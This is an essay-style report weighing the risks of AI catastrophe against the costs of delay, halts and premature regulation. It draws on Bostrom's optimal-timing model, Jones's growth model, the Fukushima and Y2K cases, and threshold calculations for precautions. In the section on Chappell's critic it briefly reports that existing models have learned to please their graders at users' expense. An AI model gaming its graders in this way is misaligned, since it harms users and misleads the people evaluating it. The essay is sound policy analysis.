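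### The case against waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so doing without it is also dangerous. The argument is unexpected from Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the present worry about AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas people who want to halt AI often compare it to Russian roulette.

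His simplest model takes the person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

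(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If successful AI would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%.

The limit also depends on age. If AI added 20 years to every life, someone with 15 years left would live longer on average at any risk below 57%, but the limit for a newborn with 79 years left would be 20%. The 40-year-old has about 41 years left, so her limit is close to the average of 33%.

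### How long to wait

The simple model compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's second model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and meanwhile people go on dying of other causes. The wait that gives the longest average life is:

wait = (1 / r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the risk of launching superintelligence today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly chance of death is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

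Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. In the first year, waiting removes about 2.5 percentage points of risk. It also exposes each person to a 2.5% chance of dying, but only half of that counts, because a launch would have killed half of those people anyway. Waiting is worthwhile at first. As the risk falls, each year removes less of it, and after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%, further waiting does more harm than good.

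The table gives the best wait for other inputs.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. At a 5% risk, the AI researchers' median estimate, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately unless safety improves extremely quickly.

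Other assumptions can change the best wait a lot. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens it from 8.8 years to about 15, because the extra centuries of life are far away and count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait drops to just under 6 years. Bostrom also calculates the best wait for people who dislike gambling with the years they already have, and it is somewhat longer.

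The model overstates the loss from a short wait. If 2.5% of people died each year, about 200 million would die next year, but at the actual rate of 170,000 a day, about 62 million would. Most people are young or middle-aged and their risk comes later, so an average of 40 years left doesn't mean a 1-in-40 chance of dying this year. The loss from the first few years of delay is therefore only about a third of what Bostrom assumes. It is smaller still for the 40-year-old, who has about a 0.2% chance of dying in the next year. By the same reasoning, an extra year's wait is now in her interest if it removes more than about 0.2 percentage points of risk. For an 85-year-old, it would have to remove far more.

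In Bostrom's later versions, safety research can speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. The best strategy in these versions is usually to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests, and finds that people do better if they base the launch date on the results than if they fix it in advance.

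### Objections to the timing model

The figure of 1,400 years depends, as Bostrom recognises, on the assumptions that superintelligence would cure ageing and that people could not do so without it. He calculates that if researchers were about to reduce age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, waiting 50 more years for safety work would add no more to people's risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so we can't tell from his tables to what extent faster progress in ordinary medical research might weaken the case for haste.

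The model also leaves out everyone not yet born. It treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Many people would think extinction much worse, because it would leave no survivors to have children and rebuild. Even modest concern for future generations changes the result. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. They could then wait about 22 years instead of 9, which would lower the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

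In Bostrom's model, everyone gets the same medicine. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. That is true only if the treatments reach them. Poor countries have often waited years for drugs that rich countries already had, and Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit outside his analysis. His model also counts only deaths, so it leaves out a permanent loss of control in which everyone survives.

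In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey that contradicts it. Bostrom's model maximises years of life, but people also care about other things, including whether humanity continues.

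Bostrom says he is considering only existing people, which Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom disown the recklessness of his conclusions. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. He has also told critics that the 97% figure is the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, not one he considers acceptable, and that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He defends studying that view by itself because it may be part of a more plausible one, and because governments already give much more weight to living citizens than to people who might exist in the distant future.

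Häggström reasonably worries about how politicians might use the paper, since the surgery comparison is easier to remember than the qualifications. But his objections don't remove the harm from delay that Bostrom describes. If AGI turned out to be safe and good at medicine, delaying it by ten years would lead to many deaths it could have prevented, and anyone making a person-affecting argument for concern about AI has to count those deaths.

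### Wealth and longer life

Charles Jones, whose work on safety spending appeared in the previous section, asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) when society should use an AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but might kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who are already well off.

Economists use a number called gamma to measure how quickly extra money loses value to a person as her consumption rises. When her consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to her if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. If gamma is above 1, there is also a limit to how good wealth can make a life.

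The table, from the 2023 working paper, gives the largest one-off extinction risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Gamma | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI raises growth to 10% and halves death rates | AI brings unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

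Gamma measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At a gamma of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth would justify only a small risk of death, because someone who is already comfortable would gain little from more wealth and would lose what she already has if she died. Extra years of life don't lose value in this way, so halving death rates raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter.

The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is almost exactly the limit for a gamma of 2 if AI brings no medical benefit. At that level, people who agreed about the danger could reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead. If AI would also double how long people live, 5% is far below the limit, and refusing to use it would be a serious mistake. The harm from unwarranted alarm therefore depends much more on what AI could do for medicine than for incomes.

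Jones also notes that poor people would accept larger risks than rich people because they value extra income more. A rich country that halted AI for everyone would impose its preference for safety on poorer people with more to gain.

These limits don't account for the option of waiting. Jones points out that it may be best to delay AI while safety research can still lower the risk, and to apply calculations like his once it no longer can. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

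### Rules that come too early

Governments could lose some of AI's benefits without banning it. Sarma and colleagues list several costs of strict rules adopted too soon or designed badly:

- A large company can afford the lawyers and auditors that compliance requires, while a start-up may not be able to.
- Limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify, could leave the technology in the hands of a few laboratories.
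- Restrictions might stop people from using today's AI for defence, for example to find and repair weaknesses in software.
- Researchers may abandon projects, or never begin them.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the last cost can't be measured, because nobody can count innovations that nobody pursued. Economists can sometimes estimate it, though. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's app store before and after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. This shows that a rule written mainly with large companies in mind can drive out many small developers. It doesn't show that the law was a mistake, since some of those apps may have been worthless or intrusive and the law also protected people's privacy.

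Officials may give these costs too little weight because they fall on many people and take years to appear, while an AI disaster would be vivid and somebody would get the blame. Sarma and colleagues also warn that anyone can defend almost any further precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Comparing the two mistakes, as this report does, is open to that abuse unless the comparison includes both the probability of catastrophe and the effect of the precaution.

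Bostrom gives a longer list of risks for pauses in particular. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, when stopping would help. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. If chips keep improving during the pause, AI could advance in a sudden jump once the pause ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require surveillance that outlasts the emergency.

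Several of these effects would make a real danger worse, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully however strong the evidence of danger is. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. That end point may also make the pause too short.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan then closed its other reactors one by one, and by September 2013 none of them was running. They had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and the price of electricity rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

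The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in 2019 that households used less electricity as those prices rose, and that more people died in very cold weather. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,500 if other places were similar. The economists put the deaths from the accident itself at about 1,200, nearly all of them connected with the evacuation and not with radiation.

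Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found a related effect in summer. After the government asked people to save electricity, they used less air conditioning, and deaths on extremely hot days rose.

These estimates don't prove that closing the reactors was wrong, because they leave out the benefit of avoiding another meltdown. That benefit was hard to judge just after an accident that the industry had considered almost impossible. The estimates also leave out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would make the closures look worse. Part of the harm came from how Japan carried out the closures, since it could have inspected its reactors in turn and kept some of them running, or protected poor households from the higher prices.

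Unwarranted alarm about AI could also harm people who are hard to identify. The people who died in cold homes had no obvious connection to nuclear policy, and economists took years to find them in the statistics. People who died because a medical advance came late would be even harder to find. But Japan could replace nuclear power with another source of electricity, and the worst plausible reactor accident would have left most of the country unharmed. Neither is true of AI, so both the benefits people would give up and the disaster they might avoid could be much larger.

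### Attention taken from present harms

Many critics think talk of extinction already does damage by drawing attention away from AI's current harms, such as misinformation and biased decisions about loans and jobs. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 headline, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For the argument to hold, these effects must also draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction increases investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler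 explanation for both the money and the worry. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, some of the money could go towards fixing today's problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news headlines about AI affect the way people rate its risks. In three experiments in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The participants then rated various risks.

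Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

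The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, or whether institutions behave like individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation that pays for research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on biased lending software. Some measures would help with both problems, however, such as requirements to test AI before release and report serious incidents.

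Messages about extinction may also be a poor use of campaigners' effort. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such messages haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in learning what works, and perhaps also in a result that supports a change of strategy.

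### Crying wolf

False alarms could also make people ignore a later, better-founded warning. Tornado warnings offer some evidence on this, because American forecasters issue them often and about 75% are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that those in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to take shelter. Respondents mostly didn't know how often their local warnings were wrong, and thought them more accurate than they were.

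However, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter found strong evidence in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent local warnings had more often been wrong, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Casualties are probably a better measure than survey answers, since people may not do what they say they would. Places with many false alarms could also differ in other ways, such as how many people live in mobile homes, though a careful comparison can allow for some of that.

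False alarms may wear out the public's trust in tornado warnings, but a warning about AI is harder to prove false. A tornado warning expires within an hour or so. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, and nobody can say before 2043 that he was wrong. People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf often cite calls for regulation instead of failed predictions. But someone can want rules for a technology because it has a 5% chance of causing disaster, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

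The accusation is fairer in some cases. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, out of concern that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but critics still bring it up when a company warns about a new system. In 2023 some campaigners proposed emergency restrictions for models no larger than ones anyone could already download, and those models turned out not to be catastrophic. Warnings that can't expire also do harm, because listeners who never learn what would count against a claim have good reason to stop listening. Advocates can protect their credibility by stating their probabilities, what they expect to see, and by when.

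### The year 2000 bug

Sceptics often point to the year 2000 computer bug as an earlier technological panic. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers might read "00" as 1900. Experts feared failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, according to the consulting firm Gartner, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

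One explanation is that the repairs worked. Programmers had fixed faults that would certainly have caused trouble, and some they missed did harm. In Sheffield, an uncorrected date error caused a hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women.

The other explanation is that people exaggerated the danger. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain and also had few serious problems. This suggests exaggeration but doesn't prove it, because those countries relied less on old, custom-made software and could install programs that American suppliers had already corrected. Both explanations are probably partly right. The most important repairs prevented serious failures, but some of the later spending went on repairs that could have waited until the systems broke.

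The two explanations are still hard to separate more than 25 years later, even though the Y2K bug was a much easier problem than AI. Engineers knew what the fault was, how to correct it and when the deadline would come. They could test a machine by setting its clock to 1 January 2000. There is no equivalent test for how an AGI will behave, so people will find it harder to identify the repairs that matter and easier to spend too much on the others.

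### Costs to one person

For individuals, the most immediate harm from alarm is anxiety. The largest surveys of anxiety about the future concern climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 39% were hesitant to have children. The survey can't show how many will have fewer children, or how many would have been anxious about something else. Climate change is also better established than an AI catastrophe. But the survey does show that fear for the future can affect a large part of a generation, and those people suffer the anxiety whether or not the fear is justified.

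Fear of an early death can also lead people to save less. The political scientist Bruce Russett and the economist Joel Slemrod reported in 1993 that Americans who had come to think nuclear war less likely tended to save more. This suggests that some people saved less while they feared a war that never happened, and were poorer in old age as a result.

The 40-year-old could make the same mistake. Suppose she pays $10,000 a year into a pension that earns 4% a year after inflation. Her contributions from age 40 to 67 will grow to about $470,000. If she stops at 40 and starts again at 50, they will grow to about $237,000, roughly half as much, though she will have had an extra $100,000 to spend in the meantime.

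Even if she accepts the panel's dates and a worried expert's conditional risk of 20%, her chance of living to see AGI that causes a catastrophe is 11.5%, so she will probably need her savings. AGI might make savings unnecessary by making everyone rich, but she might instead lose her job to it and depend on her savings more, so it doesn't give her a clear reason to stop saving.

Decisions about children are harder to reverse. A woman of 25 who waits five years to see how AI develops can usually still have a child at 30, but for a woman of 40 the same wait would probably make the decision permanent. If she wants a child and AI is her only reason to hesitate, she would be giving up something certain and important to her because of a risk that most published estimates put well below one half. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a student who leaves medical school because he expects AI to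 replace doctors or kill everyone before he qualifies. He may be able to return, but he will have lost his place and some years of income, and patients will have lost the care he would have given in those years.

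## Deciding how much concern the evidence supports

Since nobody can rule out both missing a real danger and raising a false alarm, it helps to ask how probable a catastrophe has to be before a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That probability differs from one precaution to another.

On average, a precaution prevents a loss equal to the probability of catastrophe, times the share of that risk it removes, times the size of the loss. It is worth taking if this product is larger than its cost, so the probability has to be above a threshold:

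threshold = cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

The cost and the loss must be in the same unit, here years of the 40-year-old's consumption. The probability is her chance of living to see a catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution.

### Cheap preparation and a costly halt

If an average American's life is valued at $10 million, it is worth 180 years of her consumption. Suppose a catastrophe would cost her two-thirds of that, or 120 years' consumption, since by the time it came she might well have only two-thirds as many years left as she has now. Two invented measures show how the formula works. The first is a programme of testing, incident reporting and safety research that costs each person 0.01 of a year's consumption, about $560, and removes 5% of the risk. The second is a long worldwide halt to AI development that removes half of the risk and costs each person 3 years' consumption,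 about $168,000, mostly because medicines and higher incomes arrive late.

| Measure | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | 0.01 / (120 × 0.05) | 0.17% |
| Halt | 3 / (120 × 0.5) | 5% |

The expert panel's dates and the AI researchers' median estimate of the danger gave her a 2.9% chance of living to see AGI that causes a catastrophe. That is 17 times the threshold for the programme and a little over half the threshold for the halt, so she can believe in the danger, support the programme and oppose the halt without contradicting herself.

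The programme is also worthwhile, and the halt is not, on most of the other estimates. Combining three forecasts with three conditional risks gave nine estimates earlier, from 0.09% to 16.4%. The programme is worthwhile on all of them except the one that combines a firm sceptic's conditional risk with the long forecast. The halt is worthwhile on only two, both of which assume a worried expert's conditional risk of 20%.

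The case for the programme is also much harder to overturn than the case against the halt. Evidence twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one would raise her estimate from 2.9% to 5.6%, which would make the halt worthwhile. The programme would stop being worth its cost only if she found evidence about 18 times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one.

If she doesn't know which estimate to believe, she should average them, because a median would not reflect how much she stands to lose if the worried experts are right. Equal weights on the sceptic's 0.29%, the middle figure of 2.9% and the worried expert's 11.5% give an average of 4.9%, almost exactly the threshold for the halt. Reasonable people could then disagree about a halt because they trust each group slightly differently, but those differences would not affect the programme.

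The least certain input is the share of the risk that a measure removes. If the programme removed only 0.1% of the risk, its threshold would be 8.3%, higher than the halt's. If a halt drove development into less careful countries and increased the risk, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. Measures also overlap, so if other precautions had already halved the risk, the halt would be worthwhile only for someone who originally put it above 10%.

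### Emergency rooms and courts

Hospitals and courts both make decisions under uncertainty, and they deliberately lean towards opposite errors. The philosopher Huw Price makes this comparison in *Big bang, low bar*, taking it from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks, because sending home a patient who is having one could kill them. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free, because it considers punishing an innocent person worse.

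Price concludes that someone who wants to set aside the danger of AI needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it. That seems right for investigation, but even in an emergency room, the low bar applies mainly to tests. A doctor will order a blood test on slight suspicion but wants far better evidence before opening someone's chest. The halt is closer to surgery, so it needs far better evidence than the programme, which resembles the blood test.

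Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. This is far stricter than the threshold formula. Removing a 1-in-10-million risk would be worth about 67 cents to the 40-year-old. A standard that strict probably has to rest on the value of future generations or of the biosphere, which Price mentions, and not only on the interests of people alive today.

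### Rules that avoid probabilities

The formula needs a probability, and for AGI every available probability is an opinion. Some people therefore prefer a rule that works without one.

The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Bengio appeals to the principle because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend. He writes that if countries could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI.

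The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. If AGI were banned, people could die for lack of medicines that it would have developed. Nobody can prove that the ban is harmless, so the principle forbids both the technology and the ban.

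Bengio avoids the objection by weighing one risk against the other. He would accept a slight delay in curing cancer if it lowered the chance that everyone dies. Many people would agree, but to say how long a delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk, he would need the same inputs as the threshold formula.

A related rule, which economists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein considers it in *‘We simply do not know’*, an article about cases where nobody can assign probabilities, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, it makes sense to choose B, because the extra $50 matters so little.

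Sunstein thinks maximin is reasonable when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and playing safe costs little. With AI, playing safe could cost a lot. He also imagines a society that pays to eliminate one potentially catastrophic hazard after another, which could leave it with nothing for an extremely bad hazard that has a 90% chance of happening. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and if people end up taking too many, "well, so be it". Taking too many is easier to accept when the cost is $560 than when it is $168,000.

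Under the rule of least regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies this rule to the halt, measuring regret in years of consumption. "The danger is real" here means that a catastrophe is certain without a halt.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Loses 63 (3 for the halt, plus half of 120) | Loses 3 | 3 |
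| No halt | Loses 120 | Loses 0 | 57 |

The rule clearly favours a halt, and would do so by the same margin if the chance of danger were one in a billion, because it doesn't use the odds. The answer also depends on which possibilities someone thinks to include. If the table had another column, in which AGI is safe and a halt makes her miss a treatment worth 100 years' consumption, the largest regret from halting would be 100, and the rule would favour carrying on.

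Sunstein's more practical suggestion is breakeven analysis, which needs only a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should go ahead. Similarly, someone who is sure only that her risk lies between 0.29% and 11.5% can support the programme, because it is worthwhile across the whole range. She can't decide whether to support the halt, because its threshold is inside the range.

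### Waiting to find out

Waiting is attractive because it may replace a guess with knowledge. Until 2023, American regulators were advised to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but were also warned that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency usually can't calculate those costs because it lacks the information it is waiting for.

The example can at least give a sense of scale. Suppose a worried expert, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AGI arrives, is considering whether to delay the halt for five years. The panel forecasts an 8% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031, so the chance of a catastrophe from AGI arriving by then is 1.6%. The halt would have halved that risk. Losing this protection costs, on average, about one year's consumption, while the halt itself costs three. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 1-in-3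 chance that we will learn in those five years that the halt is unnecessary.

Under the short forecast, AGI has a 38% chance of arriving by then. Five years without protection would cost 4.6 years of consumption, which is more than the total cost of the halt. A worried expert who accepts that forecast has no reason to wait, no matter how much she might learn by waiting.

Delaying the programme looks like a poor choice even to someone less worried. Assuming a conditional risk of 5% and the panel's dates, five years without the programme would cost more than twice as much as the programme itself.

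These calculations assume that a halt could begin on the day people decided they needed one, which makes waiting look better than it is. They also assume that five years would bring good evidence, although a dangerous system might pass the same tests as a safe one.

The usual argument against waiting is that nobody can undo an extinction. But halting AI development can also do permanent harm, because lifting the halt later wouldn't help anyone who had died in the meantime. Regulations also tend to be harder to change than people expect, according to Winter and Bullock's essay on AI governance, *Radical Optionality* (2026). A testing programme has neither problem, because a government could cancel it in the next budget.

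### The basic argument and its critic

*The basic argument for AI safety*, which the philosopher Richard Chappell published in January 2026, is an attempt to justify concern with as few assumptions as possible:

1. Superintelligence is only a matter of time, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose control.
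4. People should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment.

Chappell concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open which precautions to take. He considers both warranted even if there is only a 1% chance that technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade.

Whether Chappell's minimal figures justify a given measure depends on what "can't be confident" means. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving superintelligence, a 1% chance of its arrival would make the risk of catastrophe 0.1%, which is below the threshold even for the programme. If the chance of survival were 50%, the risk would be 0.5%, and the programme would be worthwhile. The figures therefore justify some investigation but don't settle whether other measures are justified. The case is much stronger over a lifetime than over a decade, because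 AGI has more time to arrive.

A critic who posts as fergusq gives any particular decade a chance of "way less than 1%". This is a prior probability, assigned before looking at specific evidence, and fergusq sees hardly any evidence to raise it because today's models can't identify and efficiently learn the abilities they lack.

This position is consistent. With a conditional risk of 5%, the programme stops being worthwhile if the 40-year-old's chance of seeing AGI in her lifetime is below about 3.3%, and four decades at 0.8% each put it just under that. But she would have to be very sure of the starting point, and Chappell replies that surprising progress and experts' expectations make AGI more likely this decade than in most others.

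The critic answers with the example of Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. A century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell responds that Lovelace could have been about 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle and still have allowed a 1% chance that it wouldn't. The example shows that early excitement can be wrong by a century, but it doesn't justify a probability far below 1%. The argument about missing abilities has also become harder to sustain now that the best agent's success rate on real freelance projects has reached 41%.

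The critic's stronger objection is that nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist. If safety work removes none of the risk, no probability can justify it. This is too pessimistic, since researchers have already found existing models learning to please their graders at users' expense. But nobody has measured how much such findings will reduce the danger from AGI, and anyone who accepts Chappell's premises still needs a reason to think the proposed measures would work.

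### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that worry about AI lets tiny chances of vast losses determine what people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That offer is worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. If Pascal had named a smaller chance, the mugger could have promised more.

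In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He uses research on existential risk, rather than magic, to argue that buying it has a minute chance of affecting humanity's enormous long-term future.

Bengio answers the similar charge of Pascal's wager by pointing out that AI researchers' median estimate of the danger is 5%, which is not a tiny probability. Thornley (2026) finds that kind of answer insufficient, because a disaster can be likely while a person's chance of preventing it is close to zero. For example, even if an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, we would have no reason to pay a man who offered to stop it by singing. Thornley still rejects the charge against AI safety, because a small number of executives and policymakers make many of the important decisions about AI, and other people have a realistic chance of influencing them.

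The relevant probability is therefore the chance that an action changes the outcome. The table uses the 2.9% estimate, and one row is based on the assumption that 10,000 people share the programme's work equally.

| Action | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| A society halts AI development | 1 in 69 |
| A society adopts the programme | 1 in 690 |
| A pedestrian looks before crossing a road | About 1 in 125,000 |
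| One of 10,000 people works on the programme | About 1 in 7 million |
| Pascal hands over his wallet | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the pedestrian's figure as a very rough guess. It shows the problem with ignoring every chance below some cut-off. Someone who ignored anything under 1 in 100,000 would never look before crossing, and at one crossing a day the risks would add up to about 12% over 41 years. A person can divide almost any sensible habit, or 10,000 people's work on a shared problem, into pieces that each fall below such a cut-off.

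So the charge fails against governments, whose chance of making a difference is one in hundreds or thousands by most published estimates. It also seems wrong at around one in a million, because people routinely take precautions against risks that small. At one in 7 million, about the chance that a single vote decides a close national election, an individual can reasonably act but should want a clear account of how the work would help. Below about one in a billion, the charge becomes fair, mainly because nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance for something that has never happened.

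The size of the loss also matters. The mugger succeeds because he can always raise his offer, but a loss of 120 years' consumption is fixed. Removing a one-in-a-billion risk of it would be worth less than a cent to the 40-year-old. The mugging is therefore mostly a problem for arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of possible future lives.

### Measures for any date

People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. In Sarma and colleagues' version of this argument, if AGI came in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050 and governments had prepared in the 2020s, they would merely have trained experts and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, and both would still be useful.

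The argument works for measures of that kind because little of the money would be wasted. It doesn't apply to a halt, which would leave nothing useful behind if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting measures by how much each depends on the date. They don't side with either the argument or its critics, who point to the drawbacks of premature rules.

| Measure | When it makes sense |
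|---|---|
| Government technical expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, forums for international coordination, safety research | Whether AGI comes early, late or by an unexpected route |
| Strict safety requirements in the near future | If AGI is close |
| Waiting to see how jobs change before helping workers | If AGI is distant |

The measures in the top row are robust, while those in the other two rows depend on an assumed date. Sarma and colleagues ask governments to say openly which date each of these measures assumes and to reconsider it as evidence comes in.

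Governments should tie different policies to different events. Security measures should respond to what an AI can do in the laboratory, since a model that can help design a pathogen is worrying before anyone sells it. Help for workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs and wages. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments need to build them before many people lose their jobs.

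Winter and Bullock propose a similar list, with more detail about the burden on companies. An abandoned American rule would have made developers of the most advanced AI report their safety tests to the government. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. They also want independent audits, and protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law.

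They recommend rules that officials can update easily. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. If the bill had become law, its definition of which models to cover would have been largely out of date by then.

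Their case for cheap measures is strong, but they go too far in saying governments should spend almost without limit on them. They argue that a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the money a thousand times over. But that depends on the size of the effect. At the 2.9% estimate, a measure with a 5% chance of removing 1% of the risk would be worth about $97 to each American, or $33 billion in all. A government could easily spend more than that.

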